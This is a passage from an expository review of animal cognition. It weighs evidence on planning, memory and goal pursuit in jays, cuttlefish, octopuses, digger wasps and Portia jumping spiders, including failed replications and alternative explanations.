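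The psychologist Sara Shettleworth thought these were the first experiments to meet the definition of planning in animals, as Sohn reports in *A meal plan for birds*. She also suggested a simpler explanation, which turned out to be hard to test.

### Full of peanuts now, hungry for them later

An animal that has eaten a lot of one food loses interest in that food but will still eat others. Psychologists call this specific satiety, and it is why free feeding works as a devaluation test in rats. It also affects storing. In *Motivational control of caching behaviour in the scrub jay, Aphelocoma coerulescens*, Clayton and Dickinson (1999) found that a meal of powdered peanuts, which jays cannot hide, made the birds store less in general and fewer peanuts in particular.

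This finding favours the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. Being full of peanuts today is no reason to expect to dislike them next week, so a far-sighted jay should have gone on storing them. The effect also gives experimenters a way to separate a bird's present want from its later one. Correia, Dickinson and Clayton used it with scrub-jays in 2007, in an experiment that Thom and Clayton (2014) summarise in *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*. For a jay whose wants were due to change, a trial went like this:

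1. The jay ate its fill of one food, say peanuts, and so was keener on dog kibble.
2. It then received both foods and could store them.
3. Before it returned to its stores, it ate its fill of kibble, so that it now wanted peanuts.

On the first trial, the jays stored less of the food they had just eaten their fill of. On the second and third trials, they had again just eaten their fill of it, but they switched to storing that food, which they would want when they came back 210 minutes later. A jay that could act only on its present appetite should have stored less of it every time.

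According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis disputed this conclusion, arguing that the jays had not preferred to store the food that would become more desirable. A jay might instead learn to store less kibble after finding that it did not want the kibble on its return. The share of peanuts in its stores would then rise without the jay expecting to want peanuts.

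In *Clever Eurasian jays plan for the future* (2011), Lucy Cheke, who worked with Clayton, explains a related worry that the scrub-jays might just have worked out which foods stored well. In a study published in 2012, Cheke and Clayton therefore gave Eurasian jays two trays, which came back at different times, and sated the birds on a different food before each return. Each food was the right choice for one tray and the wrong choice for the other, so a general rule such as "peanuts keep badly" would not help. The jays learned to store in each tray the food they would want when that tray came back, even if they did not want it when storing it.

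Only four birds took part. Thom and Clayton point out that the jays may have learned which food suited which tray without knowing that one tray would come back after the other. More generally, Cheke says that researchers know only what the animals are doing, not what they know.

Similar tests on mammals have given mixed results. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that squirrel monkeys passed, while rats and rhesus macaques appeared to fail. The review adds that critics doubt whether such tests demonstrate human-like foresight, and that some results have failed to replicate. If the successes are genuine, the ability is not specific to birds that store food. It also doesn't closely match how related a species is to humans, since macaques are more closely related to us than squirrel monkeys are.

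### Two explanations without foresight

Amodio and colleagues discuss two ways in which jays could have produced these results without thinking about the future.

One explanation is delayed learning from memory. A jay returns to a tray, finds the peanuts it now wants and remembers having put them there. This makes storing peanuts in that tray more attractive, so the jay does it again next time. The jay has to connect a reward with something it did hours earlier, but it never has to imagine its next return. This could explain both satiety experiments, in which the jays had several chances to store food and learn from the outcome. It can't explain Raby's experiments, where the jays stored food only once.

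Shettleworth's suggestion would explain that case. Jays may tend to store in each place whatever that place has lacked, which Amodio and colleagues call the compensatory caching hypothesis (caching means storing food). This tendency would be useful in the wild, because a thief that raids only one kind of food does less damage if the owner has spread each kind widely. A jay with this tendency would stock the room without breakfast because that room had lacked food in the past, without thinking about the next morning.

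The two explanations together account for all the experiments, though neither does alone. Defenders of planning can fairly say that one explanation is simpler than two. But each describes a plausible ability for a food-storing bird, and a jay could easily have both.

In Raby's experiments, the room that had lacked food in the past was also the room that would lack it the next morning, so planning and compensation led to the same choice. Amodio and colleagues separated them by making the food supply change in a pattern. Eurasian jays visited one of three compartments each morning for nine days, in a fixed order, and found food on every second day. Half of them followed this schedule, where the last row is what a bird could expect if the pattern continued:

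| Days | Compartment 1 | Compartment 2 | Compartment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Food | None | Food |
| 4–6 | None | Food | None |
| 7–9 | Food | None | Food |
| 10–12 (expected) | None | Food | None |

About three hours after the ninth visit, each jay received 50 nuts and could store them in any of the three compartments. If jays compensate for past shortages, they should choose compartment 2, where they had found food only once. But food was due in that compartment, so a jay that plans should avoid it and store nuts in compartment 1 for the next day, or in 1 and 3 for the next three days. An earlier experiment had used the same schedule but varied which of two kinds of nut the jays found, rather than whether they found food.

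Six birds completed each experiment. The researchers calculated how probable each candidate explanation was given the data, with the probabilities adding up to 1. In the experiment with food and no food, the most probable explanation (0.72) was that the jays had spread their nuts without regard to compartment. For example, a jay named Quito stored 9, 8 and 8 nuts in the three compartments, and another named Caracas stored 7, 8 and 7. Compensation had a probability of 0.16 and planning 0.002. In the experiment with two kinds of nut, the most probable explanation (0.997) was that each bird had its own taste in nuts and did not distinguish between compartments.

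The result is weak evidence against both hypotheses. Each bird had only one test per experiment, and one bird, Wellington, stored only two nuts in the entire second experiment. The morning visits lasted 15 minutes, compared with two hours in Raby's experiments. To plan correctly, a jay also had to combine a three-day cycle with a two-day cycle, and nobody checked separately whether the birds had noticed either cycle. Amodio and colleagues conclude that their data are inconsistent only with very large effects of planning or compensation. They also point out that supporters of the two hypotheses had set no limit on how complicated a pattern a jay could follow, so a supporter who now blames the difficulty of the task is adding a new condition to the hypothesis.

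### Other results that did not hold up

A closer repetition of Raby's first experiment, using Canada jays, found no evidence of planning. These birds live in the northern forests of North America and depend on stored food in winter. *No evidence for future planning in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)* (2021) reports that they stored food where it was usually available, the opposite of what the scrub-jays had done. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* notes the contrast between the two species.

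Canada jays are competent at storing food. In *Food Caching Decisions in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, Martin found that captive birds favoured conifers as hiding places, protected their stores when theft was a risk and adjusted the nutrients in what they stored. They failed only to provide for a short-term shortage. Perhaps a bird that stores food for a whole winter has little reason to prepare for one missed breakfast. That would explain the difference between the species, but it would also mean that the scrub-jays' success reflects a specialised skill more than a general ability to plan.

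Researchers have also had trouble replicating evidence that jays outwit thieves. Earlier studies reported that Eurasian jays watched by another jay preferred to hide food behind an opaque barrier, and to hide food that the watcher had already eaten its fill of. Amodio et al., in *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, ran five experiments, including repetitions of the earlier ones, and found little evidence of either preference. In one experiment with seven birds, the jays should have hidden more food out of view when the watcher still wanted it. The median share they hid out of view was 17 per cent when the watcher had eaten a different food and 50 per cent when it was full of the same food. This is the opposite of the expected pattern, but with so few birds the difference could easily be due to chance.

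None of these failed replications repeated the satiety experiments, but they show that a striking result from a few jays can mislead. Clayton's laboratory ran both of the main satiety experiments on jays and several of the failed replications, so it is willing to publish negative results. But the birds are few and take months to test, and an effect found in four of them may reflect those individuals as much as the species. The claim that jays act against their present appetite for the sake of a later one is therefore plausible but not well established.

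### An inherited drive and a flexible memory

There is better evidence that jays have a strong inherited drive to store food. Clayton, Griffiths and Bennett (1994), in *Storage of stones by Jays Garrulus glandarius*, found that five captive Eurasian jays hid stones when there was no food to hide, and strongly preferred smooth, undamaged stones that looked like acorns. Jays cannot eat stones, so the hiding cannot depend on the bird expecting a meal.

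The jays' drive to store food also persists without reward, though reward can change where they store it. *The control of food-caching behavior by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* (de Kort, Correia and colleagues, 2007) reports that jays with only one place to store food kept using it even though they were never rewarded for doing so. A rat normally stops pressing a lever eventually if it gets no reward. When the jays had two places to choose from and were rewarded for storing in only one, they quickly learned to use that one.

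Thom and Clayton found something similar with delays. They gave eight scrub-jays mealworms to store in three trays, which they returned after 1, 25 and 49 hours. The birds showed no preference between the trays, even though food that returns sooner is less likely to rot and animals generally prefer earlier rewards. In a second experiment, with one tray, the jays stored an average of 5.24 worms when they got it back after seven minutes and 4.97 when they got it back after 26 hours. They may not have learned the delays, or may not have cared about them. Either way, a jay can store food that it will get back two days later without keeping that benefit in mind, because the drive to store is enough.

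Jays' memory for their stores is much more impressive. In *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays*, Clayton and Dickinson (1998) let scrub-jays hide peanuts, which keep, and wax worms, which rot. The birds learned to leave the worms alone once they had been hidden for 124 hours. To do this, a jay has to remember what it hid, where and how long ago. Psychologists call this episodic-like memory because it resembles human memory for particular events, but nobody can tell whether the bird relives them. *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory through the incidental encoding* extends the finding to a second species with a different test, in which the birds had to use details of an event that they had no reason to memorise at the time.

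Jays can also combine such memories with what they want now. In other work from 1999, Clayton and Dickinson gave scrub-jays a devaluation test. Each jay hid three peanuts in one side of each of two trays, and three pieces of kibble in the other side. Three hours later it took back the peanuts from the first tray and the kibble from the second, so the first tray held only kibble and the second only peanuts. The experimenters then fed the jay one of the foods, say kibble, until it no longer wanted it. They secretly emptied both trays and let the jay search them.

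The jays searched more in the second tray, mainly on the side where the peanuts should still have been. The trays were empty, so the jays could not have been following a smell. An associative account, in which the jays merely prefer the tray more strongly linked to peanuts, wrongly predicts that they would go to the first tray. Each jay had met peanuts there six times, three when hiding them and three when taking them back, but only three times in the second tray.

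This is better evidence of flexible goal pursuit than the tool and token experiments with apes and ravens, which included no such test. It doesn't test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, though, because a jay full of kibble already wants peanuts when it starts to search.

Jays seem to pursue a fixed goal by intelligent means. A jay does not seem to decide whether storing food is worthwhile, but it learns where to store food, remembers what it stored and when, and searches for the food it currently wants. This conclusion would hold even if none of the disputed planning experiments replicated, although it is also based on small groups of captive birds.

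Supporters of the coupling claim expect persistence to bring benefits, and the jays that stored food without reward did keep going long enough to discover a better place when one became available. But their persistence came from a drive that did not respond to results, so long persistence is weaker evidence of a goal held in mind than it looks. Supporters of the separation claim can add that the drive and the memory seem to be distinct in jays. However, no jay has the memory without the drive, so jays cannot show that problem-solving is possible without any goal.

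Jays are also a limited test of general problem-solving because they evolved to store food. Their results on other tasks are mixed. *Convergent cognitive evolution* (Amodio, 2020) reports that Eurasian jays did not spontaneously choose tools of the right size or shape, but could use sticks, which they had not used as tools before, on a task they already knew.

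## Octopuses and cuttlefish: flexible behaviour in short, mostly solitary lives

Apes, ravens and jays are all vertebrates, and their problem-solving seems to build on a system for pursuing rewards that they inherited from a common ancestor. Octopuses, cuttlefish and squid are cephalopods, a group of molluscs more closely related to snails and clams than to any vertebrate. The last ancestor they shared with us lived more than 550 million years ago. Among animals with large brains, cephalopods therefore provide the most independent test of whether problem-solving and goal pursuit are linked.

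The test isn't perfectly independent, because that ancestor presumably had to find food and may already have had some simple way of seeking it. But it probably wasn't much of a problem-solver, since its descendants also include sea slugs, which have neither large brains nor very flexible behaviour.

A cephalopod's nervous system also makes its behaviour harder to interpret. *Grow Smart and Die Young* (Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of neurons in an octopus at up to 500 million, with up to 60 per cent of them outside the central brain. The brain combines sensory information and decides what to do, but neurons in the arms can carry out basic movements themselves. If an arm reaches into a crevice and pulls out a crab, an observer can't assume that the brain directed every movement towards catching it. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* warns more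 generally against projecting properties of our own minds onto animals built so differently.

Octopuses and cuttlefish are not closely related. *Giant genome of the vampire squid reveals the derived state* dates their split to about 260 to 235 million years ago, not very long after mammals and birds diverged. A result from one group may therefore not hold for the other, which matters because most of the controlled experiments on waiting and memory used cuttlefish, while most of the famous stories are about octopuses.

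### Clever animals that die young

Among vertebrates, large brains usually go with long lives and a long period of growing up. Cephalopods break this pattern, as a comparison by Amodio and colleagues shows:

| | Cephalopods | Crow family | Apes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifespan | 6 months to 2 years | Over 15 years | Over 40 years |
| Care of young | None | Yes | Yes |
| Long-term social bonds | None | With a mate | With several individuals |
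| Breeding | Often only once | Repeatedly | Repeatedly |
| Danger from predators | High | Limited | Limited |

Amodio and colleagues trace the combination of large brains and short lives to the loss of the shell. Around 530 million years ago, the protective shell of some snail-like molluscs became a buoyancy device. Arms and a centralised brain seem to have appeared at about the same time. Around 275 million years ago, the shell moved inside the body in the ancestors of cuttlefish and squid and disappeared in those of octopuses. Without an outer shell, these animals could live in many new places but were easy prey. If predators are likely to kill an animal soon, natural selection favours breeding early over living long. Predators and difficult prey also made flexible behaviour more useful.

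Nautiluses fit this account. They are the only living cephalopods that still have an external shell, and they live for up to 20 years and breed several times. Octopuses in the deep sea, where predators are scarce, have guarded their eggs for more than 50 months. Several groups of sea slugs also lost their shells and evolved short lives, but they came to rely on defences such as poison. Amodio and colleagues suggest that the slugs' brains were too simple at the outset for them to evolve intelligence as a defence.

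The biologist Ernesto Mollo objected that an octopus without a shell would have had to avoid predators while its intelligence was still evolving, and concluded that the intelligence must have come first (Mind Matters, 2019). The shell-loss account already places some brain growth before the loss, so the disagreement is partly over how much the brain had grown by then. *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* mentions other possible contributors, including sophisticated vision and the unusually large neurons of molluscs. Social life is a less likely cause, according to the comparative study *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*.

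For the coupling claim, the shortness of these animals' lives matters more than its cause. An animal that dies within two years and never meets its parents has little use for distant goals. If any animal has evolved to solve a broad range of problems without persistently pursuing goals, a cephalopod is a plausible candidate.

### Waiting two minutes for a shrimp

Alexandra Schnell and colleagues tested one kind of persistence in *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (2021), using a task modelled on the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow immediately or wait and get two. The University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub standard snacks* describes the procedure. Each cuttlefish had two Perspex chambers in its tank. One contained a piece of king prawn, which the cuttlefish could eat at once. The other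 contained a live grass shrimp, which it preferred but could get only by waiting and leaving the prawn alone. The wait began at 10 seconds and increased by 10 seconds at a time.

Six cuttlefish took part in the experiment, and two others refused. All six waited for the shrimp, and their longest waits ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. Some large-brained vertebrates wait no longer than that. While they waited, the cuttlefish turned their bodies away from the prawn they could have eaten immediately, as if to distract themselves.

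The researchers then tested how quickly the cuttlefish learned which of two markers, one dark grey and one white, brought a reward. The markers appeared in random positions, so the cuttlefish had to learn the colour rather than the position. Once a cuttlefish had learned the correct colour, the researchers switched the reward to the other one. The cuttlefish that had waited longer for the shrimp learned faster both before and after the switch.

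If the coupling claim is right, persistence and problem-solving should rise and fall together, but few experiments have measured both in the same animals. The correlation between self-control and learning in cuttlefish comes from only six animals, and a calmer or healthier animal might do better at both tasks. Both tasks also require holding back, from the prawn in one and from the previously rewarded colour in the other. Learning a colour rule and then its reverse is also much narrower than solving many kinds of new problems. In Live Science's *Cuttlefish show self-control, pass 'marshmallow test'*, Schnell said researchers would need other tests, such as spatial memory, to link self-control to intelligence.

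Learned values alone may be enough to produce the cuttlefish's restraint, as they were in Lind's simulated ravens. The delay lengthened gradually, so each cuttlefish had many chances to learn that leaving the prawn alone led to a shrimp. Nicola Clayton, the study's senior author, says self-control requires an understanding that passing up something now can lead to something better later, but the experiment doesn't establish that the cuttlefish had this understanding.

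The researchers suggest that cuttlefish are patient because they rely on camouflage. A cuttlefish stays still on the seabed for long periods to avoid predators and comes out only briefly to hunt, so it may do best to strike only at good prey. If this is right, patience evolved for hiding and feeding, and its connection with learning ability may be incidental. That would be consistent with the separation claim, but nobody has tested the explanation.

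### Crabs by day, shrimp by night

Two minutes is a short wait compared with a raven's overnight delay. In *Cuttlefish show flexible and future-dependent foraging cognition*, Billard, Schnell and colleagues (2020) tested over a longer period whether cuttlefish eat less during the day when better food is due in the evening. The 29 young animals, 19 in Normandy and 10 at Woods Hole in the United States, all preferred shrimp to crab.

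In the first experiment, each cuttlefish received a crab every morning. Some also received a shrimp every evening, while others received one on random evenings. Over 16 days, the cuttlefish that received shrimp every evening ate fewer and fewer crabs, while those that received shrimp at random kept eating crabs. When the experimenters swapped the two schedules, the animals changed their eating habits accordingly.

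In the second, harder experiment, the cuttlefish received two crabs every morning and two shrimp every second evening. They learned to eat fewer crabs on days when shrimp were due. Hunger cannot explain this, because a cuttlefish that had eaten shrimp the night before should have been less hungry in the morning, but it ate more crabs that day.

The animals took an average of 23 days in Normandy and 31 at Woods Hole to reach the target of eight correct choices in ten days. A cuttlefish that chose at random would also reach it sooner or later, so the better evidence is the overall difference in crab-eating between the two kinds of day, which appeared in both laboratories. (Jays may learn faster than cuttlefish, but by this measure the nine days that Eurasian jays had to notice a more complicated pattern look short.)

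An evening without shrimp meant shrimp the next evening, so each cuttlefish could use the previous night to predict its next evening meal. It may have worked this out, or it may just have learned that skipping the crabs after a night without shrimp left it with more appetite for a better meal. Billard and colleagues mention anticipatory contrast, in which an animal eats less of one food when a better one regularly follows. They do not call the behaviour planning, because they did not test whether the cuttlefish could act independently of their current desires. The animals presumably wanted shrimp all day, so the result does not contradict the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis about future needs.

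Cuttlefish have the kind of memory that planning would need. Christelle Jozet-Alves and colleagues reported in 2013 that cuttlefish remember what they ate, where and how long ago, much as jays remember their food stores. In a later version of the task, different prey became available again after one hour or three, so a cuttlefish could do well only by keeping track of all three facts. In *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish* (2021), Schnell, Clayton and colleagues tested six young adults and six animals near the end of their lives. The old cuttlefish had kept this ability, which declines with age in humans. Cuttlefish have no hippocampus, the part of the brain this kind of memory depends on in mammals.

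*Cuttlefish retrieve whether they smelt or saw a previously encountered item* reports that all the cuttlefish tested could remember after an hour whether they had seen or smelt a prey item, and most could after three hours. These results make it less likely that a short life prevents an animal from connecting events that are hours apart. It is still unknown how cephalopods evolved such abilities. Pendleton and Clayton (2026), in *Time in mind*, leave open whether cephalopods and corvids evolved them under similar or different pressures.

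### Whether the choice depends on what the food is worth now

None of these experiments is a devaluation test, so they do not show that a cuttlefish chooses an action because of how much it currently wants the result. Such a test seems feasible. A cuttlefish could learn to approach one marker for crab and another for shrimp, eat its fill of shrimp, and then choose between the markers with no food on offer. If it knew what each marker led to, it should favour the crab marker.

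The closest cuttlefish experiment to the rat lever experiments dates from 2004 and is cited by Billard and colleagues. Researchers coated a cuttlefish's preferred prey with bitter quinine, and the animal changed its preference. The quinine lowered the value of the food, but the cuttlefish may simply have come to dislike the look of that prey. The rat's task is more demanding because it has to press less for a food that isn't there.

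Another result is evidence against flexible goal pursuit. In *Learned valuation during forage decision-making in cuttlefish*, cuttlefish were first rewarded for choosing one shrimp over none. When they could then choose between one shrimp and two, the earlier reward made them favour the single shrimp. An animal that compared the expected meals should have chosen two. The cuttlefish seem to have attached value to the option that had recently paid off, much as starlings overvalue a key they learned to peck when hungry. But they may choose this way only in some conditions, just as rats act out of habit only in some conditions.

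Devaluation tests need to control carefully how much the animals eat beforehand. *The effect of unexpected rewards on decision making in cuttlefish* found that six cuttlefish chose their prey faster after eating a tiny shrimp. A small meal apparently increases their appetite, so only a large one could be expected to make them value the food less.

### Jars, coconut shells and play

Octopuses are better known for problem-solving than cuttlefish, but the evidence varies a good deal in quality. The best comes from laboratory tasks with food. Common octopuses have removed the lids of jars and opened opaque boxes to reach hidden prey. In a 2016 experiment, octopuses pulled L-shaped food containers out of crevices, whichever way the container was turned and whether or not they could see it. Amodio and colleagues think simple trial and error cannot explain the results on these tasks.

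These tasks were new to the animals, but they resemble what octopuses do in the wild. An octopus feeding on a clam or mussel may pull the shell open or drill a hole and inject a paralysing toxin, depending on the prey's size and species. Adults place their holes better than young octopuses, so experience probably improves the technique. Opening a jar is therefore good evidence that octopuses can extend a natural skill to an artificial object, but weaker evidence that they can solve kinds of problems evolution did not prepare them for.

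In the most famous case, veined octopuses collect pairs of coconut shell halves, carry them across the seabed and later assemble them into a shelter. Carrying the shells is awkward and makes the animal conspicuous, and they give no protection until it stops, so the octopus seems to accept a disadvantage now for safety later. But the evidence consists of observations in the wild, and the shells themselves may have become attractive, as the stones may have for the ravens. The octopus may associate them with an earlier escape or with the relief of being under cover.

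Amodio proposes an experiment to distinguish these explanations. An octopus would first get to know two compartments, one with a fixed shelter and the other with no shelter and a screen showing predators. The octopus could then take a portable den into each. If it plans, it should take the den only into the dangerous compartment. Amodio warns that even this result would need a follow-up, since an octopus stressed by the dangerous compartment might cling to the den without thinking ahead.

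Amodio wrote in early 2020 that nobody had yet tested octopus tool use in a laboratory. His own 2017 pilot study in Naples had only two octopuses, and both brought down an out-of-reach food container by pulling a rod attached to it. Almost any movement of the rod would have worked, so the pilot shows that such experiments are practical but shows little about how octopuses understand tools.

Play is relevant because it may come from intrinsic motivation. Researchers have seen octopuses squirt water at floating objects and have classified some of this behaviour as play. If the classification is right, octopuses explore what objects do even when there is no food to gain, as many mammals do. Such exploration could help an animal discover solutions without aiming at any of them. But these observations don't show that octopuses later use what they learn in play to solve problems.

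Other claims are still anecdotes. Pliny the Elder and a nineteenth-century naturalist both reported octopuses wedging a pebble between the halves of a large clam so that it could not close. A BBC film crew recorded an octopus covering itself with shells and stones while sharks were hunting it. Octopuses have also joined groupers, which are large fish, on what look like cooperative hunts, but nobody has seen an octopus catch anything during these hunts. Such stories have a long history. According to *Cephalopod Behavior*, Aristotle thought the octopus curious but stupid, and Darwin described one that seemed to stare back at him.

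The psychologist Jennifer Mather argues that cephalopods are capable of causal reasoning, foresight and imagination, the abilities that Emery and Clayton attributed to apes and corvids. One of her examples is that octopuses learn to avoid hermit crabs that carry stinging anemones. Amodio replies that a few stings would be enough to teach an octopus this by association, and he calls the broader claim "highly speculative". He thinks cephalopods and large-brained vertebrates have converged in behaviour, but that researchers have done too few tests to know whether similar mental processes produce it.

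### Are octopuses clever without long-term goals?

Octopuses mostly live alone and die young, but the evidence doesn't establish either that they are broad problem-solvers or that they pursue nothing for long. Both would have to be true for the octopus to be the counterexample that the separation claim needs.

Octopuses behave in many different ways, but most of their well-documented solutions involve getting food out of hard-to-reach places or avoiding predators. Amodio and colleagues review no set of octopus tests nearly as broad as the one ravens have taken, so what other kinds of problems octopuses can solve is largely unknown.

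The evidence reviewed here does not show that octopuses have weak goals, because it includes no fair test of persistence that they failed. Their use of coconut shells has been observed but not tested in an experiment, and waiting times were measured in cuttlefish, whose lineage split from that of octopuses more than 230 million years ago.

A short life limits how far ahead an animal can usefully plan, but it need not stop the animal from holding a goal for an hour or a day. Foraging octopuses avoid places where they found and ate prey on previous days, which suggests that they update their searches from one day to the next. Some deep-sea octopuses guard their eggs for over four years. This shows that octopuses can persist at a task, but the persistence probably comes from an inherited drive, like a jay's drive to store food. Nobody has shown that the mother has the hatching of her young in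 mind, so it would be a mistake to credit her with a four-year plan.

Octopuses may be less flexible in their goals than in how they pursue them. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* describes a study in which octopuses chose crabs over clams by three to one, although eating a crab took twice as much energy and yielded less. In another species, early experience with other prey did not reverse the preference for crabs. Octopuses may simply like the taste, and an animal can pursue a strong preference flexibly. On present evidence, they look more like animals with a few strong wants and many ways of satisfying them than like problem-solvers without goals.

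Cephalopods make it less plausible that flexible behaviour needs a long life, parental care or lasting social bonds. The nautilus supports the same conclusion, since it lives about ten times as long as most of its relatives but has a much smaller brain. *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* calls for a fuller survey of what nautiluses can learn. If that survey also measured how long they keep trying, it could help show whether persistence in cephalopods goes with a long life or a large brain.

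## Wasps, jumping spiders and bumblebees: goal pursuit in small brains

Insects and spiders are arthropods, as are most animal species. Their line separated from ours as long ago as the cephalopods' did, but they never evolved large brains. A honey bee has about a million neurons, far fewer than an octopus. If only broadly intelligent animals could pursue goals flexibly or persistently, arthropods would be unlikely to do either. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have assumed they can't. For decades, their favourite evidence was a story about a wasp.

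### The wasp that went back inside forty times

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket with her sting, drags it to her burrow and lays an egg beside it, so that her young will have fresh food. Before taking the cricket in, she leaves it at the entrance and goes inside alone for a moment. In 1879 the French naturalist Henri Fabre described moving the cricket a few inches away during this visit. The wasp came out, brought the cricket back to the entrance and again went inside alone. Fabre did this forty times with the same wasp, and she never dragged the cricket straight in.

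The engineer Dean Wooldridge retold the story in a 1963 book about the brain and compared the wasp's routine to a set of computer subroutines. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for about thirty years, partly to raise the worry that people might be sphexish too, only less obviously. Two other philosophers, Peter Carruthers and Ruth Millikan, wrote about the wasp's grasp of its goal. Carruthers wrote that the wasp appears to have no conception of the overall goal of the sequence, and Millikan that the wasp seems not to understand her purpose well enough to know when she has achieved it. On this reading, the wasp shows only goal-oriented behaviour.

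In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its origins and found exceptions from the start. Fabre himself tried the experiment on another colony of the same species, and after two or three attempts those wasps seized the cricket and took it straight in. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham then got a similar result with a different species. Wooldridge's apparent source, a 1931 biology book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, described the Peckhams' wasp in the same paragraph as Fabre's. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams and didn't name Fabre, which made the story harder to check. The table gives the results Keijzer collected from the main studies before 1960.

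| Observer | Wasp | Visits before she took the prey straight in |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, two colonies | Yellow-winged *Sphex* | She never did, in up to 40 repeats |
| Fabre, another colony | Yellow-winged *Sphex* | Two or three in the first wasp |
| The Peckhams | American *Sphex* | Four to seven |
| Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 |
| Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | At most three or four |

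Some wasps keep repeating the visit, but many do not. In the most systematic study, in 1985, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps and moved each one's prey to as many as 15 positions around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten stopped repeating it and took the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

The repetition may also be less stupid than it looks. Some wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow so that they can come out head first and grab the prey. To skip the visit, such a wasp has to learn to turn round outside. Brockmann thought the routine almost certainly also kept prey from getting stuck, which can easily happen if a wasp pulls it in backwards.

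The wasps that stopped making the visit changed their method after it had repeatedly failed, which is part of flexible goal pursuit. But a response can also weaken through repetition alone. A wasp that had lost the urge to inspect the burrow this way would drag the cricket in without knowing what the visit was for. Walter Teschner saw a more inventive solution in a wasp nesting on a steep slope. Her caterpillar slid away six times as she turned round to grab it. The seventh time, she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the opening and braked it with her legs while she turned. She had found a new way to reach the same goal, but this is a single observation of one wasp.

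Digger wasps can keep up a task for much longer than Fabre's experiment suggests. *Ammophila adriaansei* stocks each nest with caterpillars over several days and works on other nests in between. She starts some days by visiting a nest without bringing any food. Baerends replaced natural nests with plaster ones so that he could change how many caterpillars the wasp found on these visits. She then adjusted how many she brought, and one inspection could affect her behaviour through that day and even the next. She therefore remembers the state of several nests and acts on it after a long delay. This fits poorly with the view that she can't remember or adapt, but it doesn't prove that she has the survival of her larvae in mind, because an inherited rule that links what she finds to how much she brings could also explain it.

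Keijzer suggests that the story lasted because it suited people with opposite views. Fabre believed that God had created each species with fixed instincts, and he used the story to argue that insects lack real minds. Later materialists used it to argue that all minds, including ours, are mechanisms, so neither side had much reason to check it.

### Spiders that lose sight of their prey

*Portia* is a genus of small jumping spiders from Africa, Asia and Australia that prefer to eat other spiders. Some of their prey can kill them, so a direct attack is often dangerous. *Extended spider cognition* describes how *Portia* watches a motionless spider in its web from a distance, then takes a winding route that often hides the prey from view. *Portia* emerges near the top of the web and lowers itself on a thread until it can grab the spider in the centre.

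A hunter that keeps pursuing prey it can no longer see seems to be holding to a goal across a delay. In the wild, though, it might be following a smell or vibrations, or might find the prey by luck. Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson therefore studied the problem in the laboratory. *Scene analysis in the natural environment* describes an experiment of this kind. A spider stood on a pedestal in the middle of an arena, with prey in one of two trays. It could reach each tray only by climbing a bent metal rod that rose from the ground. The spider looked around for a while, climbed down to where it could no longer see the prey, and walked to the correct rod, even if that meant setting off in the opposite direction.

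Fiona Cross and Jackson later ran a stricter version, which Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020), in *Arthropod Intelligence?*, use as their main example of planning. It went as follows:

1. A spider climbed to the top of a tower, from which it could see two boxes and a raised walkway leading to each. One box held lures made from dead prey spiders, and the other held pieces of leaf of a similar size. The whole apparatus stood in water, which *Portia* avoids.
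2. The spider climbed down. The experimenters now removed both the lures and the leaves, so there was nothing left to see or smell at the end of either walkway.
3. To get to the correct walkway, the spider had to walk directly away from where the lures had been.

Of the spiders that chose a walkway, 251 took the correct one and 15 the wrong one. Each spider had only one trial and had never seen the apparatus before, so it could not have learned the route by trial and error. Jumping spiders other than *Portia* have this ability too. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports that 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders took a similar test, and that every species chose correctly more often than chance.

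The spider could do this by tracing the walkway back from the prey with its eyes and then heading for the spot where the walkway begins, without remembering the whole route. According to the same review, the spiders seemed intent on the start of the correct path as they climbed down. This would be simpler than using a mental map, but the spider would still have to remember a place and act on that memory without seeing any prey.

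Two further experiments tested whether *Portia* remembers what it is hunting. In the first, a spider saw a prey lure for 30 seconds before a shutter hid it for 90 seconds. When the shutter rose, fewer spiders attacked if the lure had been replaced by one of a different species or colour, but turning the same lure to face another way made no difference. In the second, a spider saw one or more prey, began a detour that hid them, and saw them again up to 21 minutes later. If one had become two, or two had become four, the spider was less likely to finish the detour. Changes from three to four or from three to six had no clear effect, so *Portia* may treat any number above two as "many".

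These results suggest that the spider has an expectation of what is at the end of the route. Lind's simulated ravens had no such expectation, since they stored only how good things had been. But the spiders also became less willing to continue when the number of prey increased, whereas an animal that chose its actions purely by how much food they would bring should have become more willing. Perhaps two prey spiders are more dangerous than one, or perhaps *Portia* is wary of any surprise. The experimenters changed the prey and not the spider's appetite, so this was not a devaluation test. The results are good evidence that *Portia* keeps its target in mind, but much weaker evidence that it weighs the target's value.

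*Portia* is nevertheless the best candidate so far for persistent goal pursuit by an animal with narrow abilities. It evolved to take detours to reach prey. Cross and colleagues call this ability innate but stress that innate abilities can still be flexible. However, a hunting skill counts as general problem-solving only if the spider can apply it to other kinds of problem.

### Getting off an island

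When *Portia* invades a web, it plucks the silk to imitate a trapped insect. If a signal draws a useful response from the resident spider, *Portia* repeats it. Otherwise, it tries a new one. Jackson, Cross and colleagues tested whether the spiders would also use trial and error on a problem unrelated to hunting.

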